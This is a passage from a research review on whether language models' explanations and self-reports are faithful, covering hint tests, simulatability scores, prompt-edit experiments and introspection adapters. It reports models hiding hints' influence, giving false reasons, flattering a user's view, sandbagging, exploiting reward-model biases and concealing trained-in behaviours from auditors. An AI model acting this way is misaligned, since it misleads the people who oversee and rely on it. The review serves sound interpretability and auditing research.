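DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's study, nearly twice the rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the studies, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

Different judges can score the same text very differently. Young also scored the responses with a keyword search, followed by a panel of three models for unclear cases. This method put the overall rate at 82.6% instead of 69.7%, and the rate for the professor hint at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor's belief, even if the model then presents its answer as the result of its own calculation. Such a mention may be enough for a monitor that only has to detect the hint, but it doesn't show that the hint decided the answer.

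In a rougher comparison that used only keywords, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked the model only to select an option, so it had little reason to discuss the hint in its final answer. Whatever the cause, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

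Two features of the design could also distort the scores. Young ran each version of a question only once, so some answers may have changed by chance, leaving the model no influence to report. The score also covers only answers that changed with the hint, so a model that always said the hint influenced its answer would score 100%.

### When models stop falling for hints

The hint test works only if hints change the model's answers. If a hint changes 35% of 500 answers, researchers have 175 explanations to check. If it changes 1%, they have five, probably from unusual questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this the vanishing signal problem and cites Anthropic's statement, published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, that the company had no viable dedicated tests of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. Tests that look for errors in a chain of thought have the same weakness,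 because better models make fewer errors.

Hint tests often use only questions that the model gets wrong, so that nobody can guess the hint's effect from whether the answer is correct. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, had trouble doing this with Qwen3.5-397B, a large model from Alibaba. The model rarely gave the same wrong answer consistently over ten attempts, and when it did, the answer key often seemed to be wrong. The researchers therefore had to let some hints point to the correct answer. This meant an outsider could guess the hints' effects fairly well by assuming that the model would have got the correct answers without help.

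Hints still change some models' answers. Young's hints changed between 20% and 45% of a model's answers, depending on the model, and several of those models were their developers' best open releases in early 2026. But a high score on a hint test is narrow evidence, because a model that reliably mentions hints from professors and answer keys could still leave out every other influence on its answers.

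### Measuring whether an explanation helps an observer

Another approach, simulatability, tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. It doesn't depend on tricking the model. Suppose a loan model refuses an applicant and writes that her debts are too high for her income. An observer who reads this should predict that the model will approve a similar applicant with half the debt and refuse one with the same debt but a better postcode. If the model does the opposite, its explanation was misleading.

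The observer might have predicted the right answers anyway, from general knowledge about loans. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore has an observer, which is another language model, make each prediction twice. Both times it sees the original question, the model's answer to it, and the new question. It sees the explanation only the second time. The score is the Normalized Simulatability Gain:

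NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Observers predicted Claude Opus 4.5's answers correctly 74.0% of the time without explanations and 81.4% of the time with them. Per 1,000 predictions, errors fell from 260 to 186, a net reduction of 74, so the NSG is 74 / 260, or about 28%. The reduction is net because an explanation can also turn a right prediction into a wrong one.

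An NSG of 100% would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct. Zero means they didn't help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse. Dividing by the number of errors can change which model comes out ahead:

| Model giving the explanations | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with them | Gain in points | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 | 31% |
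| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 37% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11% |

Explanations from Gemini 3 Pro raised prediction accuracy slightly more than those from Gemini 3 Flash. But Flash was easier to predict without explanations, so its explanations removed a larger share of the prediction errors.

The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most pairs came from public datasets of records about people, such as patients who might have heart disease or employees who might leave their jobs. The model made a yes-or-no prediction about each person. For the second question in a pair, the researchers chose another record from the same dataset that differed in no more than two features. Using an existing record avoids the impossible cases that automatic editing can create, such as a patient in her thirties who went through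 menopause after the age of 40. The remaining pairs were dilemmas about self-driving cars.

Explanations from all 18 models helped, with NSGs from 11% to 37%. The models didn't always answer consistently, so even an observer who knew a model's most likely answer to every question would have made some errors. For Qwen 3 32B, such an observer would have reached an NSG of 78%, while the model's explanations achieved 36%. Inconsistency therefore accounts for less than half of the explanations' shortfall from 100%.

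Some of the gain from explanations may have little to do with the models' real reasons. Without an explanation, observers too often assumed that a changed question would lead to a changed answer. Explanations reduced this error by about a third to a half, but any sensible argument for the original answer might have done the same. Explanations raised accuracy by only about 5 points for more capable observers, compared with about 11 for weaker ones.

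For the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users helped observers more than the chains of thought did. This could happen even if the chains of thought are closer to the real reasoning, because they were about five times as long and the prompt asked the model to identify the important factors only in the explanation. A chain of thought could contain the true reason, but an observer would have to find it among 700 words.

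### Explanations that mislead every observer

In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls these explanations highly misleading. But an explanation can meet this definition even if the observers would have been wrong without it, so some of these cases may just have been hard to predict.

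In one dilemma, the brakes of a self-driving car have failed. If it continues ahead, it will hit a barrier and kill the four men in the car. If it swerves, it will kill four women with the same occupations, who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue ahead, and both explained that a car shouldn't actively swerve into people. The researchers then swapped the genders, and both models chose to swerve, killing the four men crossing the road instead of the four women in the car.

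A rule against swerving can't explain both choices, while a preference for sparing women can. But each model answered each version only once, so the change in answer could also have been random. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen arbitrarily. NSG can't score that kind of explanation. To check it, researchers would have to ask the same question many times and see whether the answers varied.

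Explanations were least useful for these dilemmas, with an average NSG of 6%, compared with 43% for predictions about diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's explanations made observers worse at predicting its choices, with an NSG of −30%.

Another misleading explanation involved a prediction about income in 1994. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white female manager who had never married earned more than $50,000. Its explanation gave her occupation as the main reason and didn't mention her race or marital status. But it predicted that a Black, divorced woman with the same job, age range and education did not earn more than $50,000. Race, marital status or both apparently changed the prediction, but we can't tell which from this pair because both differed.

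Across the whole income dataset, explanations were more likely to be misleading when the two people differed in education, but not when they differed in race or sex. The researchers conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts, and weren't usually covering up a bias. That conclusion applies to averages, so explanations of individual decisions could still hide bias.

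### Finding the cause of an odd answer

Karvonen and colleagues started with strange things that models do in response to ordinary requests, rather than with questions chosen in advance, as in the tests described so far. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour, proposes causes, and tests them by editing the prompt and collecting new responses, usually 10 to 15 times for each case. A separate check scores how well the experiments support its explanation.

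In one case, a user had asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1, then adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) picks a number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, giving a result from 2 to 11. Gemma usually worked through these steps correctly, then gave the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses.

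When CHIVE renamed the two parameters a and b, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The new names make no difference to what the function does. Further edits tested competing explanations:

| Change to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename only max, to a | 17% |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
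| Remove the rest of the program | 93% |
| Add a comment that explains what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% |

The best explanation for Gemma's mistake is that the names max and min together suggest the two ends of a range, and that this suggestion overrode the arithmetic. The surrounding program wasn't the cause, because the mistake was just as common without it. A tendency to avoid criticizing badly written functions doesn't explain the mistake either, since Gemma often made it even when asked to find bugs. The explanation based on the names identifies the feature of the input that mattered, but not the computation inside the network.

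CHIVE also found unfaithful chains of thought when the prompt contained no planted hint. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. In all 30 responses it chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and in one chain of thought it gave the reason that the show had been a big hit. When CHIVE moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show's popularity may have contributed to the choice, but it can't explain this drop, because moving the show didn't change how popular it was. Like the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stockings study, the model was strongly affected by position but gave a different, plausible reason.

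### Whether reading activations helps

Tools that read a model's activations can also provide explanations of its behaviour. To test such tools, Karvonen and colleagues turned CHIVE's experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change a behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and estimated the probability that the answer was yes, first without tools and then with one of three tools.

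| What Claude Opus 4.8 could use | AUROC for predictions about Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 |
| An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations | 0.810 |
| A natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words | 0.808 |
| A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into labelled features | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped, and the result was the same for a second target model. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not benefit from the tools either. With the natural-language autoencoder, Gemini's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654.

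The same kinds of tools had worked in earlier studies, where researchers fine-tuned a model to hide something and then tried to uncover it. In those studies, a suspicious concept often appeared in the activations but nowhere in the text. In the CHIVE cases, the cause is in the prompt, and the difficulty is working out which part. The natural-language autoencoder usually described both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them in only 3 of the 479 cases where a connection existed.

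The autoencoder's descriptions could also be misleading. In one case, a user asked about the goals that Twitch streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function. Claude Opus 4.8 was closer to the right answer before it used the autoencoder. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, so Claude concluded that Gemma had thought of xQc because he was famous, and that changing the default would make no difference.

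These results apply only to tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change activations, because changing them comes close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Even a perfect score on their test would be of no direct use, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens.

One defense of the test is that it serves as a proxy for questions that editing a prompt can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because of an unwritten suspicion that it was being tested. If a tool can't identify causes that researchers already know, there is less reason to trust it about causes they don't know. By this argument, failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a tool might become very good at recognizing which phrase in a prompt mattered and still be wrong about an unwritten suspicion that doesn't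 depend on any one phrase.

### Training models to give better explanations

Researchers can also use the results of these experiments to train models. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write chains of thought that let a second model predict their answers to counterfactual inputs. In the version with hints, the second model reads the chain of thought and predicts how the first would have answered without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence plainly. Training then makes the rewritten reasoning more likely and the original less likely.

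Their score takes account of false confessions as well as omissions:

score = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the second model identifies as influenced. Specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it identifies as uninfluenced. If the second model labeled every answer as influenced by the hint, recall would be 1 but specificity would be 0, so the score would be 0.

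On tests with hints, training raised the score by about 35 points. On a set of logic problems, recall for GPT-OSS-120B rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. Prompting for more honest reasoning worked much less well. The improvement from training carried over to hints absent from training, but it was far smaller for hints against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. A large Qwen model's score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one.

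The trained models still followed the hints. In one example, a user describes eating the last donut, which her husband had been saving, and says she thinks this was morally acceptable. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with her and reasoned that eating the donut was a minor matter. After training, it gave the same answer, but wrote that it would normally call this unacceptable and would adjust its response to match her opinion.

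Hase and Potts also trained models on more varied counterfactuals, such as the same question about a different substance or with "most" changed to "least". This improved observers' predictions by only about 2 points. They found no transfer between this training and the training with hints, so models may have learned to report one kind of influence without getting better at detecting others.

Training on CHIVE's more varied experiments generalized further. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour, then tested them on hints, which the training had not included. In one test, a user gave an opinion about who was in the wrong in a story from Reddit, and the model had to say whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said yes. Afterwards, it said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion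 had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B never said yes before training, and afterwards did so in 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered. On new CHIVE cases, both trained models predicted their own behaviour about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did.

The models learned less from training on full written explanations. Their explanations of new cases became specific and confident but were often wrong. These explanations helped weaker observers but misled stronger ones, who had been doing well with only the conversation.

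### Explaining a model that training has changed

Training a model to explain itself may also change the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Suppose a model answers A with a hint and B without it, so researchers train it to say that removing the hint would change its answer. After training, the model might answer B with or without the hint, so the explanation it learned would no longer be true.

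Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested which version a trained model describes. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour while penalizing changes in that behaviour:

loss = explanation error + λ × change in behaviour

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some behaviour changed anyway. In cases where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals of requests. It did this even though every explanation in its training data described the old behaviour. Binder and colleagues had seen something similar when they changed GPT-4o's behaviour after training it to predict itself.

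Without the penalty, the behaviour changed more, and the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new. Guo and colleagues think a model learns to describe its current behaviour if the training explanations remain mostly true of that behaviour throughout training. Explanations of a different model's behaviour could also work if the two models behaved similarly enough. However, an experiment with different learning rates gave evidence against this account, so other conditions probably matter too.

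Guo and colleagues also looked for a connection inside the network by copying activations from one question into another. In the model trained with the penalty, copies that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without it. This suggests that the answer and the explanation came to depend on much of the same internal information, although the researchers don't claim that the model is aware of its own thinking.

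### Whether models know more than an outsider

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and Karvonen and colleagues seem to disagree about privileged access, but the other models they used for comparison were quite different. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models explain themselves better than other models explain them. Karvonen and colleagues found that a model trained to predict itself did no better than another model trained on the same data.

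*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 emphasized that she had only recently joined, while Sonnet 4.5 emphasized her low salary for someone of her age and education. The second question described an employee with a higher degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet 4.5 predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted both answers correctly when they saw each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when they saw the other model's explanation instead.

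On average, the advantage of a model's own explanations was small. For the GPT-5 models, the NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from other models. The difference was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points for every family, so explanations from other models provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The Gemma 3 models had an advantage of 1.7 points even though they don't produce hidden chains of thought, so drawing on these can't be the only source of the advantage.

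The outside models in this comparison had little chance to do well. They had seen none of the first model's other answers, and each was explaining its own answer, which happened to be the same, rather than the first model's decision. The result is good evidence that explanations contain some information specific to the model that wrote them, but an outsider might have been able to learn the same information from that model's past behaviour.

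Karvonen and colleagues used a cross-prediction control, which trains a second model on the same examples of a model's behaviour. They trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 examples of Qwen's behaviour, and repeated this with examples of Llama's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

| | *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Karvonen and colleagues |
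|---|---|---|
| Task | Explain a classification or a moral choice | Predict whether an edit changes an unusual behaviour |
| Special training | None | 23,944 examples of the target's behaviour |
| What the outsider knew about the model | Its answer to one question | The same examples, and the conversation in question |
| Advantage over the outsider | 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG | None found |

Both results could be correct. A model's description of its own behavior may be informative to someone who hasn't seen its decisions, but someone who has studied thousands of them could already know the same things. If so, a bank with good records of its loan model's decisions might learn as much from a second model given those records as from asking the first.

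The failure to find an advantage is also inconclusive. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found one for hints using the same two models, though Binder and colleagues had found none with a different pair. Karvonen and colleagues suggest the effect may be fragile. Alternatively, the trained models may still have been learning how the target generally behaves, and might need more examples of such varied behaviour before they could use any private information.

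The two studies also had differing results on whether ordinary explanations are useful. Before training, the Qwen models' explanations of CHIVE cases didn't improve observers' predictions. Karvonen and colleagues think the tasks may explain the difference, because it is easier to say which of a dozen listed facts about a patient mattered than to explain a strange mistake in a long conversation.

A better test of privileged access would combine the two designs. Researchers could train a near-copy of a model on thousands of the model's past answers, then have both models explain the same new answer and see which explanation helps observers more.

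## Training a known fact into a model and asking about it

Fine-tuning lets researchers choose the fact a model will be asked to report, instead of discovering it by experiment. They pick a preference, habit or weighting and train the model on examples that show the trait but never describe it. Then they ask the model about the trait in a new conversation.

A bank could do this by training its loan model on decisions that depend heavily on how long applicants have lived at their address and hardly at all on income. The training text would contain only application forms and decisions. If the model later reported that its decisions depended mostly on length of residence, it couldn't have learned this from typical refusal letters, which give income and debt as reasons.

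### Risky choices, insecure code and a word game

Jan Betley and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). In one experiment, they fine-tuned models to take the riskier option in choices such as a guaranteed sum of money or a 50% chance of a larger one, without ever labelling that option as risky. Lindsey recounts that a model answered "Risk-seeking" when the researchers asked about its predisposition in choosing between lotteries. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another model, trained on insecure code, that could state "The code I write is insecure".

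A third experiment used a game in which the model has to get the user to say a certain word, such as "ring", without saying it first or giving away the aim. After fine-tuning a model to play, the researchers asked it to name the word.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three experiments on open models.

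| What the model learned | Model | Example of a question | Answers that matched the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| To take risks | Gemma-2-9B | Whether it prefers risk or safety | 100% |
| To write insecure code | Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | Whether its code is secure or insecure | 82% |
| To get people to say "ring" | Gemma-2-27B | Which of ten words it wants the user to say | 72% |
| To get people to say "spring" | Gemma-2-27B | The same | 68% |

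The word game has the lowest scores but is the hardest to pass by luck, since a random guess among ten words would be right only 10% of the time.

Models can have more trouble reporting a habit that appears only under certain conditions. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. The model followed this rule almost perfectly on new choices, but when asked whether it had such a rule, it answered less accurately than before training. Betley and colleagues got better results on this task, so success may depend on the model or training details.

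### Models that rate themselves as harmful

Fine-tuning can also produce traits that the training examples don't show. Some models trained on insecure code or wrong answers to trivia questions start to repeat stereotypes, encourage violence and give dangerous advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) produced emergent misalignment in three sizes of GPT-4.1, then tried to reverse it by fine-tuning the models on secure code or correct answers. At each stage they scored how harmful the models' responses were and how harmful the models said they were, using questions such as whether they were good or evil, and harmless or harmful. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and were close to 0 at the start.

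| Most recent training | Harmfulness of responses | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The self-ratings rose and fell with the harmfulness of the models' behaviour, but after the corrective trivia training they fell much further than the harmfulness did. This happened mainly in the two smaller models, which rated themselves as nearly harmless while still giving harmful responses. The comparison may exaggerate their error a little, because the harmfulness score used only the worst of ten responses to each prompt, while a self-rating may describe typical behaviour.

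The trivia models may also have called themselves harmful for a simpler reason. They had learned to give wrong answers, and the wrong answer to "Are you harmless or harmful?" is the opposite of what a chatbot normally says. This explanation fits the models trained on insecure code less well, so their increase, though smaller, is better evidence.

### A constant push towards risk

Wang and colleagues examined what fine-tuning on risky or safe choices had changed inside Gemma. They had used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small added set, called an adapter. They recorded what the adapter added to the activations when the model read a training example and when it read about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions pointed in almost the same direction both times, so the adapter's effect was mostly constant across inputs. For a model trained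 to choose safely, the ten tokens that this direction favoured most included "cautious", "lowering", and Chinese and Kannada words for reducing, but also "clarinet".

The researchers could also directly train a single fixed vector to add to the activations. This worked as well as an adapter at making the model describe itself as risk-seeking or cautious. Bozoukov and colleagues found that a single vector could also reproduce the reports about insecure code and the word game.

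Lindsey takes the result on risk as a sign that models know about such tendencies partly through introspection. But the result also resembles Lindsey's example of a model that says it is thinking about love only because researchers have stimulated it to write "love". A model with a constant push towards risk might answer "risk" to any question that offers the word. Researchers could check by asking it about other people's attitudes to risk. If it called everybody risk-seeking, its answer about itself would not be evidence of how it saw itself.

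### Five hundred random weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave each model hundreds of unrelated preferences at once, so a single push towards one concept can't explain their results. They invented 100 customers, many named after famous characters, each shopping for one kind of thing. Macbeth was buying a flat and Thor a refrigerator. Each pair of options differed on five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight from −100 to 100 for each one. The customer always chose the option with the higher weighted total of scores. This is the formula that Morris and colleagues had fitted to people's choices, with the scores adjusted so that different units are comparable.

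Suppose Macbeth has the following weights and has to choose between two flats.

| Attribute | Weight | Score of flat A | Score of flat B | Value added to A | Value added to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −60 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −54 | −12 |
| Ceiling height | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Natural light | 80 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 24 | 48 |
| Quiet | −10 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −8 | −3 |
| Walkable area | 40 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 24 | 16 |
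| Total | | | | −4 | 59 |

Macbeth takes flat B. If he liked space, with a weight of 60 instead of −60, he would take flat A by 104 to 83. The training example contains only the two descriptions and the letter B, so a model has to learn from many such choices that Macbeth dislikes large flats.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each customer, or 5,000 in total. The models might not have learned the intended weights exactly, so the researchers estimated the weights that each model was really using. They had it make 50 new choices for each customer and fitted a logistic regression:

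P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅)))

where P(A) is the probability of choosing option A, each w is the weight of an attribute, and each d is A's score on that attribute minus B's. For the two flats, the differences are 0.7, 0, −0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. One choice is compatible with many sets of weights, but 50 choices narrow them down. The estimated weights had a correlation of 0.84 with the intended ones for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini.

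The researchers then showed the models more pairs of options and asked how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without asking them to choose an option. Each request was a separate conversation, so a model couldn't look back at its earlier choices. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and those estimated from the fine-tuned models' choices.

| Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
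|---|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense was almost no help in guessing the weights, as the first row shows. GPT-4o's reports had a correlation of 0.54 with its weights and so accounted for about 29% of their variation. The reports were therefore informative but contained substantial errors.

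Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report better by giving them the correct weights for half the customers, then tested them on the other half. The models became nearly as accurate as people were when they reported on their choices between homes. The improvement can't have come from memorizing answers, because the weights for the second half never appeared in the training text.

Training also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had planted. The researchers asked the models to choose for 100 new customers, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, and then to report their weights. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This result is more useful to developers, who mostly want to know about natural preferences like these. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because GPT-4o's ideas about what Jean Valjean would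 want in a cereal probably follow common sense, and another model might guess them equally well. Some of the improvement may also have come from learning how to use the scale, such as by giving negative numbers to attributes that a customer dislikes.

### Adapters that make a model describe its habits

Researchers can also train one adapter to elicit reports from many models. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 4,760 versions of Qwen3-4B, each to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, when a message began with a secret code. They then trained an adapter on 4,660 of them to make each one name its topic. When asked for their topics, the other 100 versions gave answers that averaged 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the right topic with the adapter, compared with 1.21 without it.

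The method had clear limits. An adapter trained to reveal the three-digit codes got none of the 100 right. Goel and colleagues suggest that a network may be able to recognize a code without holding it in a form it can read out, much as a website can check a password without storing it. The adapter for topics also failed on models that had learned news stories.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much broader results with a larger model and more varied training. They fine-tuned several hundred copies of Llama-3.3-70B to do things such as downplay fire risks, always buy the cheapest home, or add mistakes when a user wants help with spelling. They first trained an adapter to make copies describe their own behaviour. They then used it to collect descriptions from copies it hadn't been trained on, scored those descriptions, and trained the adapter to make accurate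 ones more likely than inaccurate ones.

They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and not to confess to them. An AI agent investigated each model with the adapter's help and made ten guesses about the behaviour. At least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter alone produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

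These measures are generous because an auditor who doesn't know the answer still has to work out which of ten guesses is right. When scoring the adapter's own descriptions, the judge also accepted vague ones. For example, "issues with response length" would count as correct for a model that gave very long answers.

The adapter also reports behaviours that a model doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that other researchers had trained to underperform on purpose, and 33.0% of the responses claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models that don't underperform. Even when the claim was true, the details were usually wrong. The responses often said that the model would fail unless the user gave a password, which was true of models in the adapter's training but not of these two. False reports were especially common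 when the researchers applied the adapter to the original Llama model.

In another test, a model had learned habits that exploited the biases of a reward model, which scores outputs during reinforcement learning. The model's answers revealed 2 of the 52 habits without the adapter and 16 with it, but never mentioned their common purpose, which was to get high scores.

An adapter might bring out knowledge the model already had, or it might add a new ability to detect the effects of fine-tuning. Shenoy and colleagues favour the first explanation because much simpler adapters also work. Adding one fixed list of numbers to a single layer of Qwen3-14B more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that this is introspection in a strict sense. Singh and colleagues are more sceptical of training in general, because it may install a mechanism for one task instead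 of revealing an existing ability.

### Whether the reports come from stored descriptions

Fine-tuning might store a description of a trait along with the trait itself. When researchers ask about Macbeth's choice of flat, the model could recall that Macbeth dislikes large flats as it recalls the capital of France, without monitoring how it makes the choice. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and Singh and colleagues agree that the experiments do not rule it out.

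Other experiments show that models can learn general facts of this kind from scattered examples. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma on distances and directions between real cities and a place given a code name, such as "City 12345". With the right kind of fine-tuning, the model could sometimes name the real city. Other versions were trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as 3x + 2, and could then describe the rule. Reporting these facts isn't introspection, and Macbeth's preferences in flats could be the same kind of fact. They may not even be facts about the model, because it was answering on Macbeth's behalf.

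The usual controls are good at excluding other explanations but don't exclude this one.

| Possible source of an accurate report | Control | Does it exclude this source? |
|---|---|---|
| A description in the training text | Leave out all descriptions of the trait | Yes |
| Common sense | Draw the weights at random and question the model before fine-tuning too | Yes, but only for planted weights |
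| Earlier choices in the conversation | Ask in a new conversation | Yes |
| Information that an outsider could learn from the model's choices | Give a second model the same choices | It could, but Plunkett and colleagues didn't test this |
| A description stored during fine-tuning | None of these | No |

Singh and colleagues point out that anyone who collects enough of the model's choices can estimate its weights, as the researchers did. The model therefore has privileged access only compared with an outsider who sees a single conversation.

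A better test of monitoring would take a model that has learned the wrong weights and check which weights its reports match. Reports based on the training examples should match the intended weights, while reports based on monitoring should match the weights the model uses. In Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, the two sets of weights were too similar to separate easily. Guo and colleagues separated old behaviour from new in their training on prompt edits, and found that explanations could follow the new behaviour.

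Researchers could also change how a model decides without further training, so that it couldn't store a new description of itself. Vaugrante and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model, and each round could have changed its description of itself along with its behaviour. Wang and colleagues' fixed push comes closer because it doesn't change the model's weights. But they trained the push on risky choices, so it might also carry the description "risky".

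In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) directly altered the computation of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than guessing, although a model fine-tuned for this task was almost always right. The eight models' poor results make it more likely that reports from similar models come from stored descriptions. However, the models had at most 15 billion weights, and noticing a disturbance is a different task from reporting a preference.

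For a bank, the danger of a stored description is that something might later change the loan model's decisions but not the description.

### Why planted traits may be easier to report

Models often do much worse at reporting traits that nobody planted. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about habits typical of chatbots, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. The average correlation between their answers and people's ratings of their behaviour was only 0.09, although it was 0.40 for wordiness. In Blandfort and Pawar's nine evaluations, models given only a description of the situation did no better on average than those in Contreras's study.

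One likely reason is that fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples leaves an unusually clear trace. The push that Wang and colleagues found was present even when the model was processing text about Trafalgar. A natural habit may come from many parts of training and leave no single trace that a model could report.

A planted trait is also a change from the model's earlier behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues tested whether this matters by planting the same two behaviours either before or after training an adapter. The adapter reported them 22% and 26% of the time when they were planted after its training, but 8% and 10% of the time when they were planted before it and so were present throughout.

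Planted traits are usually easy to put into words, because researchers often start with a description such as "takes risks" and write examples to fit it. By contrast, nobody designed Gemma's confusion over a function with parameters called max and min, and researchers needed a series of experiments to find a good description of it.

Finally, models may have stock answers about their natural traits. Post-training teaches them to present themselves as helpful and honest, and Blandfort and Pawar found that they often flatly denied giving in to pressure or misusing tools. Asking which of two situations would bring out more of a behaviour, instead of how often it would happen, raised the average correlation from 0.04 to 0.22, which suggests that some of the failure comes from denial. Training in a new fact makes this less of a problem, because GPT-4o is unlikely to have learned a stock answer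 about Macbeth's preferences in flats from ordinary training.

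## Comparing a model's account with its internal activity

Researchers can also compare a model's explanation with measurements of the computation it describes. The best-known comparison is about a simple sum.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens.

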